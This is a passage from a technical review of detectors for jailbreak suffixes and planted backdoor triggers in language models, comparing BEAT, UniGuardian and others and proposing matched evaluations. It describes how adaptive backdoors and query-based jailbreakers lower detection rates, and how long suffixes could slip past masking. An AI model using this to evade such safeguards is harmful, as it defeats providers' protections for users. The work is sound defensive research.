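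An attacker needs a tailored suffix to work on only one request, and has no reason to search for one that also works on the probe. The lower scores in the second row fit this explanation. But if tailored suffixes had no effect on other requests, BEAT's AUROC should have been near 50%. It was 91%, which suggests that many of them also work on requests they weren't tailored to.

The lower TPR matters more to a defender because an attacker who wants one particular answer doesn't need a universal suffix, and BEAT missed 45% of the tailored ones. This result also means that BEAT's success depends on how well a string transfers between requests, whether or not anyone planted it. A planted trigger is easier to detect because the attacker usually trains it on a range of harmful requests so that it will work on new ones.

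The high scores may have another cause, because BEAT measures how much the answers change, not whether the model complies. A block of gibberish or a page of example dialogue might lead the model to word its refusal differently, or to ask what the text means, without complying with the probe. The jailbreak test included only successful attacks, so it can't rule this out. A useful control would be to run BEAT on failed suffixes and on random strings of the same length. If they scored as high as the working suffixes, BEAT would be reacting to the extra text in the prompt, whether or not it jailbreaks the model.

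The order of the text may also help BEAT detect suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect of universal suffixes to the last few tokens before the model's answer. BEAT puts the user's prompt after the probe, so a suffix stays at the end, where it normally works. Putting the prompt first would separate the suffix from the answer and might make the suffix harder to detect.

Researchers could test the natural-trigger hypothesis more finely by counting how many different requests each suffix unlocks and comparing that count with the suffix's BEAT score. If the hypothesis is right, the score should rise steadily with the count. Even then, BEAT's success wouldn't show that the two threats share a mechanism, because BEAT responds to lost refusals whatever caused them.

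### When the attacker expects the probe

BEAT failed when the attacker knew the probe in advance and planned the poisoning around it. Its AUROC fell from 99.84% to 42.58%, which means triggered prompts tended to look slightly less suspicious than clean ones. Yi and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic. They argue that the number of possible probes is practically unlimited and that a defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random.

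The reply is reasonable for backdoors, because the attacker has to commit to a probe before training, while the defender can choose a new one at any time. But the defender would have to write private probes, since AdvBench is public. The reply also assumes that changing the probe restores detection, and the experiment tested only the probe the attacker knew. Using several probes at once should make the attack harder. In the ordinary tests, averaging over five probes raised the AUROC to 100%.

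Another adaptive backdoor reduced BEAT's AUROC to 47.4%. Sampling 50 tokens of each answer instead of 10 raised it to 96.1%, but longer samples had made detection worse on ordinary triggers. A defender could check both lengths, which would take more computation. In a third test, the attacker weakened the backdoor to make it harder to detect. As BEAT's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 80.0%, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 15%. BEAT is hard to evade this way because it measures the loss of refusals that the attacker is trying to cause.

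All these adaptive tests used planted triggers. For jailbreaks, Yi and colleagues assumed that the attacker had prepared the suffix on a copy of the model without BEAT. They did not test an attacker who sends prompts to the defended system and adjusts them according to what gets through, which they left for future work. Such an attacker doesn't need to know the probe, only whether the system blocked the last attempt. Since Nasr and colleagues got past most of twelve published defenses by adapting to them, the 84.72% for universal suffixes is weak evidence of how BEAT would fare against a persistent jailbreaker.

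BEAT also can't detect payloads that leave refusals intact.

### Masking words instead of adding a request

UniGuardian aims to detect both jailbreak suffixes and backdoor triggers by hiding words in the prompt and measuring how much the model's output probabilities change. If either is steering the answer, hiding part of it should have an unusually large effect.

For a prompt of $L$ words, the method makes $2L$ copies and masks about $L^{0.3}$ randomly chosen words in each. The model first answers the original prompt. It then scores the same answer again given each masked copy. Let $\ell_{b,j}$ be the model's logits, its raw scores for every possible token, at the $j$-th of the answer's $k$ tokens given the original prompt, and $\ell_{i,j}$ the logits at the same place given copy $i$. The score for the copy is

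$$S_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(\ell_{i,j})-\sigma(\ell_{b,j})\big)^2$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1. UniGuardian converts these scores into z-scores, which give each copy's distance from the average in standard deviations. The largest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score. The method needs no training and no knowledge of the payload, but it does need the logits, so it suits a model's provider better than an outside user.

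*UniGuardian* compares the method with nine others, including SmoothLLM, ONION, several safety classifiers, and a language model that reads the prompt and its answer and decides whether to allow the prompt. The table gives the range of AUROC values, in percent, across the models and datasets in each test.

| Attack | UniGuardian | SmoothLLM | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, trigger "cf" | 93.6 to 99.9 | 58.0 to 64.6 | 84.4 to 96.3 |
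| Backdoor, trigger "I watched 3D movies" | 96.0 to 99.8 | 64.6 to 99.1 | 75.5 to 95.8 |
| Prompt injections and jailbreaks, five datasets | 74.9 to 89.5 | 48.8 to 86.0 | 57.7 to 87.4 |
| Misleading hashtags and emoticons | 75.3 to 81.2 | 49.5 to 50.3 | 55.8 to 67.7 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 96.2 to 99.3 | not reported | 54.5 to 55.4 |

UniGuardian had the best AUROC in every backdoor test. The paper says it was consistently the best against prompt injection as well, but SmoothLLM or the judge beat it in three of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothLLM did much better with the four-word trigger than with "cf". This fits the calculation that random edits usually miss a very short trigger, although SmoothLLM was used here as a detector rather than to take a vote on answers.

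These tests include neither attack in its standard form. The backdoored models responded to the trigger with an apology, the reverse of a backdoor that disables refusals. The "adversarial attacks" added tags such as "#Disappointed" to film-review sentences until the model changed its verdict. A human reader might change the verdict too, since the tag expresses a feeling. UniGuardian's score doesn't depend on refusals, so it may well work on backdoor unalignment and searched suffixes, but that would need testing.

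A rough calculation suggests that long suffixes could be hard to detect. For a prompt of 118 words, the method makes 236 copies and masks four words in each, so about eight copies will hide a single-word trigger. If each of those eight changes the answer by the same amount and the other copies don't change it at all, the eight will have a z-score of about 5.3, which stands out clearly. But if a 20-word suffix stops working whenever any of its words is masked, about 53% of the copies will disable it. Because these copies are the majority, their z-score is only about 0.9. Real scores vary more than this, and a suffix may depend on a few crucial words, which would make it easier to detect.

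The calculation also treats the suspicion score as an ordinary z-score. With 236 copies, an ordinary z-score can't exceed about 15, yet some reported scores for triggered prompts were above 4,000. The software probably standardizes the scores differently, which could change how it handles long suffixes.

The high AUROC for human-written jailbreaks seems to contradict the calculation, since those attacks are spread over a lot of text. Prompt length may have contributed, because a longer prompt produces more masked copies, and the largest of many scores tends to be higher than the largest of a few, even for a clean prompt. Comparing the jailbreaks with clean prompts of the same length would show how much of the result is due to length. When another model rewrote harmful requests to make them subtler, UniGuardian's AUROC was 66.9%, compared with 81.2% for the language model acting as judge.

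The main results also count only successful attacks and include no TPR at a fixed false alarm rate, so they are hard to compare with BEAT's. Speed is another difference. On a 32-billion-parameter model, checking a prompt from one of the injection datasets took 18.4 seconds, or 7.3 seconds when the check was combined with writing the answer.

### Which threats do the 2026 detectors combine?

*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a later detector, covers backdoors and prompt injection but not jailbreaks, and only detects attacks that force the model to produce a fixed text. Like ConfGuard, it looks for long stretches in which the model is nearly certain of every token, but it measures certainty by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Harmless answers can also contain such stretches, for instance in a well-known phrase, so when DualSentinel finds one, it stops the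 answer, adds an instruction to rephrase the request creatively, and runs the model again. It reports an attack only if the low-entropy stretch comes back.

On ordinary instructions, DualSentinel caught 96.7% of attacks on Llama 2 models with a false alarm rate of 13.2%, and 96.5% on Qwen2.5 models with a rate of 5.0%. These false alarm rates are far above the paper's claim of "near-zero", but the second run seems to reduce them. ConfGuard, which has no second run, caught about 98% of attacks on both families, with false alarm rates of 32.9% on Llama 2 and 17.5% on Qwen2.5.

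The same design makes DualSentinel a poor fit for the attacks that BEAT covers. A model with backdoor unalignment and a jailbroken model both write a new answer to each harmful request, so neither should produce a long run of near-certain tokens. Pang, Hao and colleagues tested DualSentinel only on attacks with fixed target texts.

*SALLIE* (2026) checks prompts, which may include images, for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. It uses the model's internal activations to classify a prompt before the model generates an answer. Its training data groups both attacks into a single malicious class. A backdoor trigger is neither kind of attack, and the model may process it differently, so good results on jailbreaks wouldn't show that SALLIE can detect triggers.

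In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) use "unified" to mean that one method works across different backdoors. In Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, they found internal features shared by backdoors with different behaviors. Suppressing the features made the attacks succeed less often, and amplifying them produced the attackers' chosen behavior on clean prompts.

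Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened suffixes by suppressing the mechanism behind them. Researchers could instead suppress the features that a planted trigger relies on and test whether a universal suffix still works. If it did, a detector built on those features would miss the suffix, even if BEAT gave the two attacks similar scores.

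## How should a defense be tested before it is claimed for both?

A defense claimed for both threats should be tested against suffixes and triggers on the same model, with the same requests and threshold. BEAT has not been tested this way. Yi and colleagues tested it against triggers in backdoored Llama, Mistral and GPT models but against suffixes in a Vicuna model with no backdoor, so the gap between 100% and 85% may come from the models as well as the attacks. Results from different papers are even harder to compare because they often measure different things.

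### Why the published numbers don't line up

Papers usually report TPR for detectors and ASR for cleaners. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and evaluation of jailbreak defenses, give definitions that connect the two. With a detector in place, an attack succeeds only if the detector lets the prompt through and the model then gives a harmful answer:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}=\Pr[\text{prompt passes and answer is harmful}]\le 1-\mathrm{TPR}$$

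Suppose an attack works 80% of the time without a defense, and a detector catches 90% of the attacked prompts. The defended ASR is 8% if the detector's misses are independent of whether the attack works. It could be as low as 0% if the detector misses only failed attacks, or as high as 10% if it misses only working ones. An AUROC can't be converted this way because it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

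Even two ASRs for the same attack can differ because researchers judge success differently. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks, compared six automatic judges with human labels on 300 prompts and responses. The phrase-matching judge of Zou and colleagues, whose approach Jain and colleagues followed, agreed with the labels only 56% of the time and counted 64% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt agreed 91% of the time. Against Llama 2, searched suffixes succeeded 51% of the time in the SmoothLLM paper but 3% of the time in *JailbreakBench*. Chao and colleagues think their figures for this attack are lower than earlier ones mainly because they used harder requests and a stricter judge.

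Models also differ in how often they comply without the attack. In *BackdoorLLM*, backdoored versions of Mistral-7B complied with 58% of harmful requests that carried no trigger, while backdoored versions of Llama 2 13B complied with 10%. Even a cleaner that removed every trigger would therefore get very different ASRs on the two models.

In the same benchmark, a defense's success depended heavily on the payload. CROW, a defense that retrains the model to make its internal activations more consistent, cut the ASR from 84% to 5% when the trigger forced a refusal, but the ASR with CROW was 86% when the trigger disabled refusals. *BackdoorLLM* suggests that a fixed refusal is easier to suppress than harmful answers that differ with each request.

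The defense table in *BackdoorLLM* probably has a copying error in its baseline for these jailbreak backdoors. It lists an average ASR of 96% without a defense and 83% to 86% with five of the six defenses. The undefended figures are identical to the ones the paper reports elsewhere for a different payload, sentiment misclassification, on the same model. The paper's undefended average for jailbreaking is 84%, and against that baseline the five defenses did almost nothing. The lower baseline also fits the paper's statement that some defenses raised the ASR, which would be false against the 96% baseline.

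A defense's false alarm rate depends on which clean prompts are used to test it. *JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is matched with a question about which businesses have illegally used charitable donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests with no defense, while Vicuna refused 9%. Neither this collection nor the mixed clean set that Yi and colleagues used resembles ordinary traffic.

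The choice of attack can also change which defense looks best. The table lists ASRs on Vicuna from *JailbreakBench*, in percent. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains.

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched suffix | 80 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| PAIR (ordinary prose) | 69 | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| Written template plus random search | 89 | 88 | 68 | 24 |

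Erase-and-Check was the weakest of the three defenses against suffixes found by search and the strongest against the other two attacks. Chao and colleagues found all these jailbreaks on the undefended model and then reused them against the defenses, so the figures are only a lower bound on the success of an attacker who prepared for the defense.

### What the benchmarks include

A shared benchmark could remove many of these differences, but the jailbreak and backdoor literatures each have their own. The table covers the October 2024 version of *JailbreakBench* and the May 2025 version of *BackdoorLLM*. Both teams said they would add defenses, so the current code may include more.

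| Input defense | *JailbreakBench* | *BackdoorLLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Yes | No |
| Leave-one-out filtering | No | No |
| Paraphrasing with a language model | No | No |
| SmoothLLM | Yes | No |
| Harmful probe, as in BEAT | No | No |

The defense in *JailbreakBench* that is closest to paraphrasing replaces each word with a synonym 5% of the time. The fifth defense removes words that aren't in an English dictionary, which would also delete a trigger such as "cf" but not a fluent phrase.

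Most of the seven defenses in *BackdoorLLM* change the model or the way it generates text, such as by pruning its weights or adjusting how randomly it picks words. The exception uses GPT-4 to check whether a trigger is present. The benchmark uses perplexity to check whether a defense has damaged the model's writing, not to filter prompts. No defense appears in both benchmarks, so their results can't be used to compare how any one defense performs against the two threats.

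### A matched test

The proposed test starts with one chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Researchers fine-tune two copies on the same ordinary conversations and refusals, and give only one copy extra examples that plant a trigger. The other copy also needs fine-tuning because fine-tuning itself can change how often a model refuses. In *BackdoorLLM*, Llama 2 7B complied with 21% of harmful requests before the poisoning and 33% afterwards, even when the requests contained no trigger.

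The suffixes and triggers should also match in length and perplexity, because length alone can determine whether a perplexity filter catches them. The researchers could search for suffixes on the clean copy, then generate random strings with the same number of tokens and about the same perplexity. After checking that a random string has no effect on the clean copy, they would plant it as a trigger in the other copy. They would add each suffix and trigger to the same requests.

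| String added to the request | Clean copy | Backdoored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix found by search | Complies | May comply |
| Random string, planted as a trigger | Refuses | Complies |
| Random string, not planted | Refuses | Refuses |

The third row is a control for detectors, such as BEAT, that might react to any odd text. The researchers should then repeat the test with fluent strings. If a defense stops suffixes and triggers equally often once they match in form, the differences in earlier results probably came from the form of the text. If a gap remains, whether someone planted the string affects how well the defense works.

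Matching triggers to suffixes helps answer a scientific question, but it limits the test to triggers that look like suffixes, which a real backdoor attacker has no reason to choose. The test therefore also needs very short triggers and triggers based on sentence structure or uncommon names.

Researchers testing a detector should set one threshold on benign prompts and keep it for both attacks. The number of prompts limits how low a false alarm rate they can verify. When Yi and colleagues chose a threshold automatically, they used about 100 prompts, so the five highest scores determined the cutoff. Sampling error alone could then move the true false alarm rate by about four percentage points in either direction. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 new benign prompts with no false alarms.

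For both cleaners and detectors, researchers should report how often an attacked request leads to a harmful answer, alongside the rate for the same request without the added string. An ordinary classifier for harmful requests is a useful control because it might stop both attacks without detecting the suffix or the trigger. A specialized defense should outperform that classifier to be worth using.

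This still leaves the problem of judging answers. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided it by counting an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". The matched test could include a version of this, with one attacker planting a trigger for the word and the other searching for a suffix that produces it. Checking for the word would eliminate judging errors. It would also show which defenses work only when the payload is to make the model stop refusing.

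### Two kinds of adaptive attacker

Testing against fixed strings can make a weak defense look nearly perfect. In 2024, Kim and colleagues trained models to avoid the word "purple" and put a paraphraser in front of them. The paraphraser stopped nearly every suffix prepared without it in mind. When the researchers took the paraphraser into account, they broke the defense, as they did with the two other input defenses they tried.

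In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a much broader test, attacking twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defenses included special instructions, safety training, separate detectors and checks that depend on a secret. The researchers used automated searches, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

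The twelve defenses did not include a perplexity filter, a paraphraser, SmoothLLM or BEAT, so the results don't give success rates for those. But they do bear on BEAT's assumption that the defender can keep the probe secret. MELON, one of the twelve, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. Keeping that prompt secret helped only a little, since an automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% with full knowledge.

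*BackdoorLLM* does not give its seven backdoor defenses an equal test, because it uses existing attacks that nobody adapted to them. Yi and colleagues did adapt several attacks to BEAT, but they were testing only their own defense. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work that broke backdoor defenses, but did not test any themselves.

A fair test would give each attacker a suitable budget. The jailbreaker should see whether the system blocked each prompt and get a fixed number of attempts, some of them made by people. The backdoor attacker should know how the defense works before choosing a trigger and poisoning the model, then get a fixed number of training runs. Because a query and a training run require such different resources, the results should show separately how each attacker's success grows with the budget. A single average could hide the fact that a defense works against one attacker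 and fails against the other.

### False alarms among a million prompts

Even a detector that catches every attack can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger, and its detector has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 5%. It flags all 100 attacks and about 50,000 innocent prompts. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{100}{100+0.05\times 999{,}900}\approx 0.2\%$$

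Yi and colleagues, by contrast, used 100 triggered prompts for every 200 clean ones in their tests. The same detector would raise only ten false alarms for every 100 triggered prompts, and 91% of its alarms would be real.

When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate (FPR) matters more than the catch rate. A detector that caught half the attacks and flagged 0.1% of clean prompts would raise about 1,050 alarms, and nearly 5% of them would be real. To make half of all alarms real, a detector that caught every attack would need an FPR of about 0.01%. Published results at 5% FPR don't show whether any of these detectors can reach a rate that low.

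Blocking every flagged prompt at a 5% false positive rate would refuse 50,000 innocent requests to stop 100 attacks. The provider could instead paraphrase only the flagged prompts, as Jain and colleagues suggest. If paraphrasing spoils one answer in ten, about 5,000 innocent users would get a poor answer, compared with about 100,000 if the provider paraphrased all traffic. But if paraphrasing disables only 90% of the triggers, ten of the 100 attacks would still get through, which may be acceptable for a general chatbot but not for an agent that can move money.

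Another option is to send flagged prompts to a second check. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 835 hours. A second detector with a 5% FPR would reduce the false alarms to about 2,500 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. They may well be related, since a rare name can both raise a prompt's perplexity and confuse a translation system. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that stacking detectors didn't stop adaptive ones.

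### What each check costs

Wang, Ji and colleagues measure a defense's overhead by the extra delay and peak memory it adds. Neither measures total computation. SmoothLLM can process its altered copies in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer, but the provider still has to run the model on every copy.

The table shows the estimated extra work for a 200-word prompt and a 300-token answer. The estimates assume one token per prompt word, ten copies for SmoothLLM, and the usual settings for BEAT.

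| Defense | Extra work | Extra tokens written by a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | One pass over the prompt by a small model | 0 |
| Leave-one-out filtering | 201 passes by a small model | 0 |
| Paraphrasing to clean the prompt | One rewrite | About 200 |
| SmoothLLM | Nine additional answers and ten judgments | 2,700 |
| BEAT | Ten samples of ten tokens | 100 |

Leave-one-out filtering takes a lot of compute for long prompts, because both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with the prompt. For a document of 10,000 words, the small model would have to process about 100 million words. Paraphrasing takes more compute as a detector than as a cleaner, because the protected model has to answer both the original prompt and the paraphrase.

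BEAT took an average of 0.92 seconds per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, on a server with eight GPUs. At that rate, a million prompts processed one after another would take about 256 hours. Yi and colleagues found BEAT faster than back-translation and faster than deleting words and querying the chat model each time, but slower than ONION. Comparing only the first word of each sample cut BEAT's time to 0.41 seconds.

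A provider could save most of that time by running a perplexity filter first and sending only the most suspicious 5% of prompts to BEAT, which would then take about 13 hours. But a fluent trigger would pass the perplexity filter and never reach BEAT, so the combination would miss attacks that BEAT might have caught on its own.
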